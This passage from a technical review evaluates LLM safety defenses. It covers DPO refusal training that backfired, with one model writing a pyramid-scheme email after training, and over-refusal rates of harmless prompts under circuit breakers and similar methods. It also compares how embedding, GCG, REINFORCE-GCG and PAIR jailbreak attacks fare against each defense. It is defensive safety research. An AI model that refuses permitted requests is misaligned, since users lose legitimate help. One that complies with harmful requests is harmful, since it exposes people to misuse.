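| Protects next-token probabilities | Not applicable | No | Yes | Yes | Not in the contrastive loss |
| Hard examples | Optional mining | No | No | Optional, 30% altered states | No |

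## Language-model training on contrasted examples that are too alike

The best controlled evidence that training a language model on overly similar examples can backfire comes from preference training, which uses no loss on hidden states. In one experiment, training two models only to refuse harmful requests made them refuse much less often. For representation-based defenses, the evidence is mostly over-refusal rates, reported by researchers proposing rival methods.

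### Direct preference optimization and likelihood displacement

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on choices between two answers. Each example has a prompt, a preferred answer y⁺ and a dispreferred answer y⁻. Let p be the probability that the model in training gives an answer, and p₀ the probability that a frozen copy gives it. The loss is

L = −ln σ( β [ ln(p(y⁺)/p₀(y⁺)) − ln(p(y⁻)/p₀(y⁻)) ] )

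σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant, often 0.1. Like the triplet loss, this loss depends only on a difference, and it falls whenever the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the dispreferred one.

Suppose the log probabilities of the preferred and dispreferred answers start at −10 and −11, and training moves them to −12 and −20. The first falls by 2 and the second by 9, so the bracket grows from 0 to 7 and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.40. Training has therefore reduced the loss, as intended, while making the preferred answer about seven times less likely.

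Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term likelihood displacement for when the average log probability of the preferred answers falls even though the loss is also falling. Since probabilities add up to 1, other answers must become more likely. The displacement is benign if those answers are about as good as the preferred ones, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

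### Training a model to prefer "No" over "Never"

Other researchers had blamed likelihood displacement on long answers, large datasets or limited model capacity. Razin and colleagues removed most of these complications by running DPO for 100 steps on a single prompt with one-token answers. Each prompt gave a statement and asked whether the model would say it. They repeated the run with up to ten prompts for each pair of answers and discarded runs in which the loss rose at any step.

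| Model | Preferred over | Largest fall in the preferred token's probability | Gaining tokens with a different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 to 0.01 | "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 to 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 to 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 to 0.03 | None listed |

*From Razin and colleagues. The falls are averages over runs, each measured between the two training steps that give the largest fall.*

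The effect is often brief. In OLMo-1B, "Yes" had gained probability after five steps in all eight retained runs, by 0.40 on average. By step 25 it was no longer among the three biggest gainers in any run, and after 100 steps most of the probability had moved to "no" and to "No" with a leading space. In Gemma-2B, a form of "yes" was among the top gainers in at most three of ten runs at step five, while "No" gained in all ten. All these models had first had ordinary fine-tuning on one-word answers, and without it, neither OLMo-1B nor Llama-3-8B shifted notably towards tokens with a different meaning.

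A model scores each token by taking the dot product of that token's vector with the last hidden state. A DPO step moves the hidden state in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the dispreferred token's vector. In a made-up example where the first number stands for agreement, "No" is (−2, 1), "Never" is (−3, 0) and "Yes" is (2, 0). If "No" is preferred to "Never", the difference is (1, 1). Moving the hidden state by (1, 1) changes the score of "No" by −1, of "Never" by −3 and of "Yes" by +2. The step raises "No" relative to "Never", as intended, but it also raises "Yes" relative to both.

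"Never" is the more emphatic denial, so moving away from it also means moving towards agreement. Subtracting one word's vector from the other's cancels most of what they have in common, and the remainder can point in almost any direction. In all six pairs that Razin and colleagues measured, most of the difference was at right angles to the preferred token's vector. They also proved that, when training on a single pair of one-token answers, the preferred token can't lose probability if the hidden state stays fixed and only the token vectors change. Any such loss therefore comes from changes to the hidden state that both answers share.

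### The CHES score

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a measure of how alike the model's representations of the two answers are, called the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

CHES = s⁺ · s⁻ − ‖s⁺‖²

Here s⁺ is the sum of the last-layer hidden states over the preferred answer, and s⁻ is the same sum for the dispreferred answer. A higher score means the answers are more similar and predicts more displacement. If s⁺ is (3, 1) and s⁻ is (4, 0), the dot product is 12 and the squared length of s⁺ is 10, so the score is 12 − 10 = +2. If s⁻ is (0, 3) instead, the dot product is 3 and the score is 3 − 10 = −7.

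The theory gives each pair of hidden states its own weight. To simplify it into a score, Razin and colleagues set every weight to 1 after finding that over 69% of them were positive. They tested the score by ranking answer pairs from a general chat dataset, taking sets of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking, and running DPO on each set. The higher the score, the more the preferred answers' log probability fell, and in the sets with the lowest scores it rose. Neither the number of edits between the two answers nor the similarity of their final hidden states predicted the fall. Because the sets were equal in size, this is the clearest evidence that similarity within a pair matters.

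Long dispreferred answers also raise the score. Doubling an answer's length might change its summed hidden state from (4, 0) to (8, 0), raising the score from +2 to +14 without making the content any more similar. Razin and colleagues therefore used average hidden states instead of sums in their safety experiment.

### Refusal training that reduced refusals

The safety experiment used about 370 training prompts from SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests. Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct each generated two answers to every prompt. A judge marked each answer as a refusal or not, and refusals counted as preferred. Both models already refused most requests, so for over 70% of the prompts both answers were refusals. In those cases, a reward model picked the better one. In one such pair, one answer was "I cannot write an email encouraging women to join a pyramid scheme" and the other was a shorter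 refusal.

After one pass of DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT, with similar falls on held-out prompts. The Llama model now wrote the pyramid-scheme email. The training made no attempt to preserve helpfulness, so a competing goal does not explain the result.

Razin and colleagues compared several ways to prevent the fall in refusals. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores worked, as did keeping all pairs and adding a supervised term that directly rewards a higher probability for the preferred answer. Filtering the pairs raised the refusal rate more than adding the term. A third run, on human-labelled pairs that each had one refusal and one compliant answer, also avoided the fall.

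| Training | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 |
| DPO with a supervised term | +20.2 | +28.6 |
| DPO on the 5% least similar pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 |
| DPO on human-labelled pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 |

*Average change in the log probability of preferred answers, from Razin and colleagues.*

Filtering did not stop the displacement. The preferred answers became much less likely, even though the models refused more often. The remaining pairs mostly paired a refusal with a compliant answer, so the lost probability presumably went to other refusals.

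Two details make the comparison less conclusive. First, five percent of 370 pairs is about 18, less than one batch of 32, so the filtered run involved far less training. The comparison did not include a run on a random 5%, which would have separated the effect of choosing dissimilar pairs from the effect of training less. Second, Razin and colleagues chose the supervised term's weight for the highest refusal rate, but gave plain DPO the largest learning rate at which training stayed stable. A lower learning rate might have done less harm. Neither detail affects the earlier test with equal sets of 512 pairs, although that test measured log probabilities rather than refusals.

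### Replications and objections

Other researchers have confirmed that displacement happens. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that, on held-out test data, the average log probability of both chosen and rejected answers fell. A 2025 comparison of defenses indirectly tests the role of similarity. Lu and colleagues ran DPO on pairs contrasting a refusal with a harmful answer, and Llama-3-8B's compliance with plain harmful requests fell from 11.7% to 0.8%. DPO therefore doesn't generally undermine refusals, which fits the view that near-identical pairs were the problem.

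There is less agreement on the cause. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that one training step on a single pair made the preferred answer, and others similar in meaning, more likely. With many pairs, training on one pair also affected related answers in other pairs, and the paper suggests that this interference may cause displacement. Interference may well contribute, but Razin and colleagues produced displacement with only one prompt. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still cites similarity within pairs as a likely cause.

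*Differential Information Distribution* (2025) objects to treating displacement as a defect, because learning a complicated preference can require a model to spread its probability over more answers, which lowers the probability of its most likely ones. This is plausible for general chat, where Razin and colleagues also expect displacement to be mostly benign. But displacement is still a defect if it leads a model to comply with harmful requests.

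Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) present the strongest challenge to filtering in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter—If You Train Them Right*. They trained Llama-3-8B on general chat data and measured how often a judge preferred its answers to a reference model's, after adjusting for length. The rate was 9.4% for plain DPO, 8.1% when they kept 90% of the pairs by CHES score, and 6.2% when they kept half. The drop from keeping 90% is within DPO's standard error of 1.3 points, but the drop from keeping half is larger. Their own method, which used DPO on pairs with clearly different quality ratings and ordinary supervised training on the rest, reached 14.4%, so the close pairs evidently still contained useful information.

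This only partly tests Razin and colleagues' explanation. Pang and colleagues called a pair difficult if its two answers had similar quality ratings, and found that the answers in such pairs tended to be farther apart in embedding space. Two equally good answers can be completely different. Their result is a reason not to filter chat data by CHES score, but they did not measure refusals.

### Similarities to and differences from metric learning

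In metric learning, a very hard negative moves along with the anchor because the same weights produce both embeddings. In DPO, the two answers share a hidden state as well as weights, and a step meant to separate them can lower the probability of both. Both problems are worst when the contrasted items are nearly identical. The theories also start with the same simplification. Xuan and colleagues start by treating embeddings as freely movable, and Razin and colleagues treat hidden states the same way.

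But DPO's loss acts on output probabilities, not on distances. When two answers lose probability, another has to gain it, whereas two embeddings can move apart without any others moving closer. Razin and colleagues also report no collapse of the hidden states. The successful repairs were also opposites. Xuan and colleagues prevented collapse by removing the pull on the positive example, while adding a pull towards the preferred answer helped in DPO.

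The defenses also differ from DPO in how they use the frozen copy. DPO compares the trained model with it only through the gap between two answers, so the probabilities of both answers can drift. All three defenses also penalize changes on harmless text, which works more like the supervised term. The DPO result therefore makes it more plausible that contrasting near-identical examples can damage a language model, but it doesn't predict that models trained with these defenses will lose their refusals. The defenses are more likely to damage responses to harmless requests.

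### Borderline requests under circuit breakers

Harmful and harmless requests can be hard to tell apart in a model's hidden states. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) describes an experiment by Schwarz on a simple probe for harmfulness. When the harmful and harmless prompts came from unrelated sources, the probe ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one more than 99% of the time. When each harmless prompt matched a harmful one in topic and wording, this fell to between 59% and 69%, where guessing would give 50%. A more complex classifier might do better, but a defense that shifts hidden states along a harmfulness direction would probably affect both kinds of prompt.

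Lu and colleagues measured the consequences when they introduced X-Boundary, their version of circuit breakers with a separation term. Their results call for some caution because they were proposing a rival method. They trained several defenses against attacks that spread a harmful request over several conversation turns, then tested each model on four sets of harmless prompts that sound harmful.

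| Method | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added defense | 9.4 | 12.1 | 8.2 | 4.8 |
| Supervised refusal training | 37.2 | 45.9 | 46.7 | 47.2 |
| DPO | 26.7 | 30.5 | 22.8 | 7.9 |
| Gradient ascent on harmful answers | 18.6 | 49.0 | 70.4 | – |
| Circuit breakers | 34.8 | 45.6 | 31.1 | 47.8 |
| X-Boundary | 14.8 | 19.8 | 11.9 | 7.8 |

*Over-refusal in percent, averaged over four tests from the results of Lu and colleagues.*

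Circuit breakers greatly increased over-refusal on every model, but so did supervised refusal training, which has no loss on hidden states. On Llama-3-8B, the two methods differ by only about two points. A contrastive loss is clearly not necessary for this failure. DPO's effect on over-refusal looks mild on Qwen2.5-14B, but DPO also gave little protection there. The main multi-turn attack still succeeded 54.5% of the time, compared with 23.5% for circuit breakers.

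Lu and colleagues also added the ingredients of their method one at a time, starting from circuit breakers trained on ordinary harmful requests.

| Training | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers, single-turn harmful data | 17.1 | 24.5 | 12.4 |
| … plus multi-turn harmful data | 34.8 | 45.6 | 31.1 |
| … plus borderline harmless data | 19.8 | 28.2 | 19.4 |
| … plus the separation term | 14.8 | 19.8 | 11.9 |

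*Average over-refusal in percent on the same four tests, from the results of Lu and colleagues.*

Much of the over-refusal appeared only after the multi-turn data was added. This could be because those examples look more like harmless ones, but adding them also increased the amount of harmful data, so the result doesn't show which change was responsible.

The borderline training data then accounted for about 60% to 75% of the improvement, depending on the model, and the separation term accounted for the rest. On Mistral-7B, adding the borderline data alone raised one attack's success rate from 11.5% to 30%, but adding the separation term as well brought it back down to 13.5%.

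Llama-3-8B's full recovery on OR-Bench may overstate the benefit of X-Boundary, because the borderline training prompts came from a larger collection by the makers of that test. On PHTest, another set of harmless prompts, the model refused 28.7%, about twice the original 13.7%. Lu and colleagues also tuned the number of borderline examples for each model but describe no similar tuning for circuit breakers. The improvement is probably too large to come from tuning alone, but its size is uncertain.

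Low over-refusal can also mean that a defense did very little. On a Llama-based reasoning model, circuit breakers raised over-refusal by only one to three points on each test, but the main attack still succeeded 77.5% of the time, down from 83.5%.

### Refusals and garbled answers in 2026 tests

Wertheizer and colleagues, who were also proposing a rival method, later tested all three main defenses on 1,320 harmless prompts from OR-Bench's hardest subset.

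| Method | Llama-3: refusals | Llama-3: garbled | Mistral: refusals | Mistral: garbled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | −48.6 | 77.1 | −2.4 | 22.1 |
| RepBend | +9.2 | 0.1 | +9.9 | 10.0 |
| Triplet defense | −1.1 | 28.4 | +17.6 | 33.6 |
| AnchorRep | −7.7 | 0 | +4.1 | 0 |

*Change in refusals of harmless prompts, in percentage points, and share of garbled answers in percent, from Wertheizer and colleagues.*

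Refusals fell sharply with circuit breakers on Llama-3, but this is not an improvement because most of the answers were garbled instead. RepBend produced almost no garbled answers on Llama-3 but garbled a tenth of them on Mistral.

Lu and colleagues, by contrast, found that circuit breakers raised Llama-3's refusals on OR-Bench from a starting rate of 8%. The two tests evidently measured different things, since refusals could fall by 48.6 points in the other test only if the undefended model refused at least 48.6% of the prompts. The training data also differed. Both groups found that circuit breakers seriously damaged the handling of harmless requests, but their numbers can't be combined into one over-refusal rate.

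Wertheizer and colleagues also varied how strongly AnchorRep pushes harmful hidden states away from those of the second model. On Mistral, refusals of harmless prompts rose by 32 points with no push, 76 with a weak push, 4 with the chosen setting and 49 with twice that setting. The strongest push also disrupted the hidden states of harmless prompts. A measure of how similarly the two models arrange those states, where 1 means identically, fell from about 0.96 to 0.14. Wertheizer and colleagues call this a collapse, but the measure can also fall if the states scatter, so it doesn't show that different prompts received nearly the same representation. Only one of the four settings was usable, so this method needs careful tuning, and its competitors may too.

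### Experiments that vary hardness

Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, came closest to testing hard examples in safety training. They sampled 64 answers to each of 5,000 jailbreak prompts and scored each prompt's hardness by how often the model's answers were harmful. They then fine-tuned the model to answer safely on either the hardest half of the usable prompts or a random half. In the more informative runs, they mixed in an equal number of harmless prompts written to look like jailbreaks.

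| Model and training prompts | Attack success rate | Refusal of jailbreak-like harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, before training | 11.5 | 22.4 |
| Llama-3-8B, random half | 7.9 | 30.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, hardest half | 5.1 | 49.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, before training | 20.1 | 14.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, random half | 6.8 | 52.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, hardest half | 3.4 | 66.2 |

*Percent on WildJailbreak, a standard set of jailbreak prompts, from Gupta and colleagues. Training included the harmless prompts.*

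Training on harder prompts protected the models better against attacks but made them refuse more harmless requests. The true effect of hardness may be larger, since a random half also contains about half of the hardest prompts. Without the harmless prompts in the training data, choosing hard rather than random prompts made much less difference, and the models refused 79% to 91% of jailbreak-like harmless prompts. As with X-Boundary, adding borderline harmless examples to the training data removed much of this over-refusal.

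This experiment used supervised fine-tuning and defined a hard prompt as one that often fooled the model. Such a prompt doesn't necessarily have hidden states close to those of harmless text. The DPO experiment varied similarity directly, using equal sets of 512 pairs. Simko and colleagues trained the triplet defense with and without generated hard negatives, but didn't vary how hard the negatives were. No published experiment seems to have trained a representation-based defense on harmful examples at graded distances from harmless ones and then measured over-refusal. The link between hard negatives and the damage seen in these defenses therefore remains an inference.

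## The published evidence for the triplet defense

Simko and colleagues presented the triplet defense at EMNLP, a language processing conference, in November 2025. They report two main improvements over circuit breakers on Llama-3-8B. The attack success rate fell from 29% to 5% against attacks on the model's input vectors, and from 14% to 0% against an automated search for adversarial text.

All four numbers match their results tables, but the two comparisons use different versions of the defense and different judges. The 5% is for the version with generated hard negatives, scored by StrongREJECT, while the 0% is for the version without them, scored by the HarmBench judge. With StrongREJECT as the judge and no hard negatives, the rates fell from 29% to 12% and from 4% to 0%. These improvements are smaller, and they are based on few requests.

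### Models, training data and attacks

Simko and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on 10,000 harmless and 10,000 harmful examples. They trained for 1,100 steps in batches of 16 and used the same loss weights and margins for both models. Training and experiments together took about 2,000 GPU hours.

They downloaded the circuit-breaker and RepBend models released by the methods' inventors, rather than retraining them, and attacked them in the same way as their own. This avoids the metric learning error of copying low scores from a poor implementation. But the released models also differ from the triplet models in training data and training length. For example, Wertheizer and colleagues list the official circuit-breaker recipe as having only 150 steps.

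The main tests used three attacks, all of which need access to the model's weights. An embedding attack alters the vectors that the model receives in place of words. Simko and colleagues ran it on 41 harmful requests with six settings, or 246 attacks per model, and kept the most harmful answer to each request. The other two attacks, GCG and its newer variant REINFORCE-GCG, search for text to add to a request. For these, the researchers made one attempt on each of 80 requests from HarmBench.

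### Counts and intervals for the embedding attack

With 41 requests, each success adds 2.4 percentage points to the rate. The table converts the published StrongREJECT rates into counts and adds 95% Wilson intervals, which show the underlying success rates reasonably consistent with each count. It also includes two reduced versions of the triplet loss that Simko and colleagues tested to find out which terms matter. One resembles circuit breaking and the other RepBend.

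| Llama-3-8B model | Successes out of 41 | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added defense | 37 | 90% | 77–96% |
| RepBend, released model | 16 | 39% | 26–54% |
| Circuit breakers, released model | 12 | 29% | 18–44% |
| Circuit-breaker-like variant | 9 | 22% | 12–37% |
| Full triplet loss | 5 | 12% | 5–26% |
| RepBend-like variant | 3 | 7% | 3–19% |
| Full triplet loss with hard negatives | 2 | 5% | 1–16% |

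*Counts calculated from the rates of Simko and colleagues.*

All the defenses clearly help, since even RepBend's interval lies well below the undefended model's. The version with hard negatives also very probably beats circuit breakers. If the two were equally strong, a gap at least as large as 12 to 2 would occur about 0.7% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test for comparing two proportions.

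The evidence for the full triplet loss without hard negatives is weaker. By the same test, two equally strong defenses would show a gap of 12 to 5 about 10% of the time.

Every model faced the same 41 requests, so results for each request could settle this comparison. Suppose the five requests that succeeded against the triplet loss also succeeded against circuit breakers. The seven that succeeded only against circuit breakers would then all favour the triplet loss, and chance would produce such a one-sided split less than 2% of the time. If no request succeeded against both defenses, the figure would be about 14%. The description of Simko and colleagues' released code mentions saved outputs for GCG and REINFORCE-GCG, but not for the embedding attack.

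The intervals also don't account for variation between training runs, only for the choice of requests. A second run of the same method might give a different count.

### Which terms of the loss account for the gain

The RepBend-like variant is the full triplet loss without the separation term that pushes harmless states away from the harmful average. Even so, only 3 requests succeeded against it, compared with 16 against the released RepBend model. A gap that large would occur by chance about 0.1% of the time.

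Two attacks succeeded against the best version in the study, 14 fewer than against the released RepBend. Retraining RepBend's terms in the new setup was enough to reduce the number by 13.

Simko and colleagues attribute this improvement to the margins. They may be right, but the variant also differs from RepBend in its mix of distances, training length and weight on the KL term. Training may also never have reached the margin of 1,500. Retraining RepBend in the same setup without margins would have tested the explanation directly, but they report no such run.

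With the full triplet loss, which restores the separation term, the embedding attack succeeds on 5 requests instead of 3. A difference of two requests could easily be chance, so this result doesn't show that the term is harmful, but it provides no evidence of a benefit either. Simko and colleagues say the two versions perform comparably overall. They still conclude that the term is important, mainly because the full loss did slightly better on GCG and on their measure of how well a defense carries over to translated or reformatted requests.

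The circuit-breaker-like variant suggests that the new setup alone doesn't explain the gains. It used that setup too, but 9 requests succeeded against it, compared with 3 for the RepBend-like variant and 12 for the released circuit breakers. The two variants differ only in the term that gathers harmful states, so gathering them probably helps. This evidence is suggestive at best, since a gap of 9 to 3 would occur by chance about 12% of the time.

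Adding hard negatives to the full loss reduced the successes from 5 to 2, again too small a difference to interpret. The version with hard negatives differs from the simpler RepBend-like variant by only one request. Simko and colleagues did not train the RepBend-like variant with hard negatives, so we can't tell from their results whether the best version needs the separation term.

### Results across six attack settings

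The ranking of the defenses also depends on the attack settings. These are the StrongREJECT successes out of 41 for each of the six settings, which Simko and colleagues number from 0 to 5.

| Llama-3-8B model | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added defense | 23 | 11 | 28 | 29 | 10 | 30 |
| RepBend, released model | 1 | 4 | 8 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Circuit breakers, released model | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
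| Circuit-breaker-like variant | 4 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Full triplet loss | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| RepBend-like variant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Full triplet loss with hard negatives | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*Counts calculated from the rounded rates of Simko and colleagues.*

RepBend beats circuit breakers in settings 0, 1 and 4, and circuit breakers beat RepBend in the other three. Testing only setting 2 would make RepBend look much weaker, with 8 successful attacks against it and 1 against circuit breakers. Testing only setting 0 would suggest the opposite, with 1 against RepBend and 5 against circuit breakers. Simko and colleagues note that the result depends on the setting and rightly recommend testing several, which few metric learning papers did in their own comparisons.

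The same caution applies to the triplet defense. The full triplet loss did better than circuit breakers in settings 0, 1 and 4 but slightly worse in settings 2 and 3, where all its failures occurred. The version with hard negatives failed twice, both times in setting 0.

Combining the six settings is fairer than picking one, because a real attacker can try several. But the results still depend on which settings were tried, and Simko and colleagues acknowledge that more settings or more attempts could raise the success rates.

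### GCG and REINFORCE-GCG

The attacks that add text to a request give a different picture.

| Llama-3-8B model | REINFORCE-GCG, HarmBench judge | REINFORCE-GCG, StrongREJECT | GCG, HarmBench judge | GCG, StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added defense | 42 of 80 | 32 of 80 | 25 of 80 | 15 of 80 |
| Circuit breakers, released model | 11 of 80 | 3 of 80 | 2 of 70 | 1 of 70 |
| RepBend, released model | 9 of 80 | 5 of 80 | 2 of 70 | 0 |
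| Circuit-breaker-like variant | – | – | 5 of 70 | 2 of 70 |
| RepBend-like variant | – | – | 1 of 70 | 1 of 70 |
| Full triplet loss | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Full triplet loss with hard negatives | 3 of 80 | 2 of 80 | 0 | 0 |

*Counts calculated from the rates of Simko and colleagues. A dash marks a result that the paper does not give.*

The best evidence for the full triplet loss is its result on REINFORCE-GCG. None of the 80 attacks succeeded against it according to the HarmBench judge, compared with 9 against RepBend. If the two defenses were equally strong, a gap this large would occur about 0.3% of the time. The older defenses had only 3 and 5 failures according to StrongREJECT, so there was much less room for improvement, and the differences could be chance. Zero successes in 80 attacks is also compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 5%.

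The separation term might matter more against REINFORCE-GCG than against the embedding attack, but the paper gives no REINFORCE-GCG results for the two reduced variants.

Ordinary GCG hardly distinguishes the defenses, because the released models already had at most two failures each. Simko and colleagues write that the RepBend-like variant did better than RepBend across all attacks. But on GCG scored by StrongREJECT, it failed on one more request than RepBend and had a higher average harmfulness score (2.51 against 1.65, on a scale of 0 to 100), though neither difference is large enough to matter.

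Hard negatives did not help here either. REINFORCE-GCG succeeded three times with them according to the HarmBench judge and twice according to StrongREJECT, compared with zero without them. The version with hard negatives therefore looks best against the embedding attack but slightly worse against REINFORCE-GCG, though both differences could be due to chance. The generated examples are altered hidden states, so they may protect a model better against attacks on its vectors than against attacks on its input text, but nobody appears to have tested this.

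### Weaker results on Mistral-7B

On Mistral-7B, the embedding attack succeeded on 14 of 41 requests against the triplet defense and 17 against circuit breakers, as scored by StrongREJECT. The 95% intervals, 22% to 49% and 28% to 57%, mostly overlap. The order reversed under the HarmBench judge, with 40 successes against the triplet defense and 35 against circuit breakers. Simko and colleagues describe their defense's lead on this model as slight and list the model's continuing vulnerability as a limitation.

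The Mistral experiments used the Llama-3-8B settings unchanged. Settings chosen for one model may suit another poorly, so more tuning might have improved the Mistral result. But if the settings were partly fitted to the Llama tests, the Mistral result is closer to a test on fresh data, and so a more reliable guide than the Llama results to how the method would perform on a new model.

The Mistral attack results do not include RepBend, GCG, REINFORCE-GCG or the version with hard negatives, so the paper's claim to outperform both earlier defenses is based only on Llama-3-8B. Simko and colleagues evidently had a RepBend version of Mistral, because it appears in their table of Mistral's general capabilities.

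### Discrepancies in the published tables

Some of the reported numbers and descriptions are inconsistent. The inconsistencies do not change the overall ranking on the embedding attack, but they matter to anyone who reuses the numbers.

The main text and the appendix both summarize the six attack settings, but they label two columns differently. The figures labeled as the StrongREJECT success rate in one are labeled as the average StrongREJECT score in the other. The appendix labels are almost certainly right, because the success rate for 41 requests in a single setting must be a multiple of 1/41, and the highest and lowest rates in the appendix are both multiples of 1/41. The full results for each setting also agree with the appendix.

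The row for hard negatives in that summary doesn't match the full results. It gives a mean attack success rate of 0.49% and a maximum of 2.44%, or one request in 41. The full results show 5% in setting 0, or two requests, which would make the mean 0.81%. The summary may cover only five settings, since one success in 205 attacks is 0.49%. The main text also gives 2% as the highest attack success rate against the triplet defense, but the highest rate in the full results is 10% without hard negatives and 5% with them.

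According to the paper, the researchers tested GCG on 80 requests. The undefended model's rates fit that number, but the defended models' nonzero rates of 1.43%, 2.86% and 7.14% correspond to 1, 2 and 5 out of 70. The ten missing requests could matter, because the defenses differ by only a few successful GCG attacks.

Simko and colleagues describe the circuit-breaker-like variant inconsistently. They removed both terms that involve the harmful average, according to the main text and the printed formula, but a list in the appendix has them removing one of those terms and the term that holds harmless states in place. The list probably contains a mistake, because circuit breaking depends on holding harmless states in place.

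### Tests by other researchers

Two groups have since tested the triplet defense, both in papers proposing their own methods. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026) attacked the released Llama-3-8B models and averaged the verdicts of three judges.

| Llama-3-8B model | Plain harmful requests | GCG | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added defense | 3.8 | 27.7 | 55.1 |
| Circuit breakers | 11.3 | 3.8 | 32.1 |
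| RepBend | 0.0 | 0.6 | 38.8 |
| Triplet defense | 0.0 | 0.4 | 39.8 |
| Triplet defense with hard negatives | 25.6 | 22.2 | 43.6 |

*Attack success rate in percent, from Muhamed and colleagues.*

The version without hard negatives and RepBend both resisted GCG well. PAIR, an attack in which a second language model rewords the request, succeeded against both almost 40% of the time and against circuit breakers less often. Simko and colleagues did not test their defense against PAIR.

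Simko and colleagues reported no successful GCG attacks against the version with hard negatives, but Muhamed and colleagues found a 22.2% success rate. That version also did worse on plain harmful requests than the model with no added defense. The cause is unclear. The released model may not be the one that Simko and colleagues tested, or the judges may have counted answers that begin to comply but become incoherent. Circuit breakers show a milder version of the same pattern, which fits the second explanation. Until someone explains the difference, one published comparison is not enough to support the original result for hard negatives.

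Wertheizer and colleagues retrained the triplet defense, circuit breakers and RepBend on shared data. On Mistral-7B, the triplet code's default settings produced a model that garbled every answer in their test of harmless prompts. The hyperparameters published in the triplet paper avoided total failure, but the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, still fell from 57.8% to 25.5%, about what guessing would give. Simko and colleagues had reported almost no change for their own Mistral model.

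Wertheizer and colleagues' replication wasn't exact, since they list margins of 2 and 3 rather than the original paper's 500 and 1,500. Muhamed and colleagues, who also trained their own versions of the defense, started their search from the same values, so the small margins probably come from the released code. Their search used cosine distance for harmful pairs. Two cosine distances can't differ by more than 2, so a margin of 3 could never be reached, and a margin of 2 only in an extreme case. The code and the paper seem to describe noticeably different versions of the method, and in either one the margins may fail to stop the loss from pushing representations apart.

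The retrained triplet defense protected Mistral-7B against attacks developed on other models. About 1.8% of 1,900 such attacks succeeded, compared with 1.0% for circuit breakers, 1.9% for RepBend and more than 30% for the undefended model. Wertheizer and colleagues found that the triplet defense had no advantage over the older defenses, although these attacks are easier to resist than the embedding attack.

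### The flaws of metric learning papers, one by one

The table shows whether the main flaws found in metric learning papers also appear in the published work on the triplet defense. "Not reported" means that the paper does not give enough information to tell.

| Flaw in metric learning | Triplet defense | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| New method tested on a stronger network | Absent | All defenses start from the same two models |
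| Larger embeddings for the new method | Absent | The base model fixes the size of the hidden states, and the layers match RepBend's |
| Low scores copied from earlier papers | Absent | The researchers attacked the released models themselves |
| Old methods tuned less carefully | Partly present | The inventors had tuned the older defenses, but nobody retuned them for this data and training length |
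| Important training details left out | Partly present | The paper lists its settings and the code is public, but the two appear to differ |
| Settings chosen on the test examples | Not reported | The paper does not say how the researchers chose the weights, margins or number of steps |
| Best result during training reported as final | Not reported | The paper gives 1,100 steps but no rule for stopping |
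| No repeated runs | Not reported | The paper mentions no random seeds or repeated training runs |
| No confidence intervals | Present | The tables give single percentages |
| Measures that hide differences | Partly present | GCG barely separates the defenses, but the paper also uses harder attacks and two judges |
| Relevant competitors left out | Partly present | RepBend is missing from the Mistral attacks, and latent adversarial training from all of them |
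| Gains credited to the wrong cause | Partly present | The reduced variants test several terms, but not the margins or the rest of the new setup |

Latent adversarial training, a competing defense, alters a model's hidden states during training so that the model learns to resist such changes. Simko and colleagues based their hard negatives on it, so it would have been a natural baseline.

The most important unknown is how the researchers chose the defense's settings. All 80 requests for the text attacks came from HarmBench's validation set, which is suitable for testing only if it wasn't also used for tuning. If the researchers compared several margins or training lengths by attack success rate on these requests and kept the best, the reported rates would be too low, for the same reason that metric learning scores were too high. The paper doesn't establish whether they did this. They say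 they used the smaller set because each REINFORCE-GCG attack took two GPU hours, and that they expect similar results on HarmBench's larger set but have not checked.

The paper partly remedies its comparison with older methods by including reduced variants that are close to retrained versions of circuit breakers and RepBend. Few metric learning papers did anything comparable for the methods they claimed to beat. The variants also show that most of the gain over RepBend did not require the separation term. They are not properly tuned baselines, however, because they use the weights and margins listed for the full triplet loss, which may not be the best ones for a loss with fewer terms. A separate search for each variant could lower attack success rates further, and the RepBend-like variant already did slightly better than the full loss on the embedding attack.

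Simko and colleagues acknowledge that their hyperparameters and training strategy may not be optimal, because adversarial training and attacks require a lot of computation. They also warn that a model may produce incoherent text if it treats a harmless request as harmful, and they recommend additional safeguards before deployment. The version with hard negatives took up to 12 hours to train on one H200 GPU, which they say may limit its use on models with hundreds of billions of parameters.

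## Repeated runs and retuned baselines in language-model research

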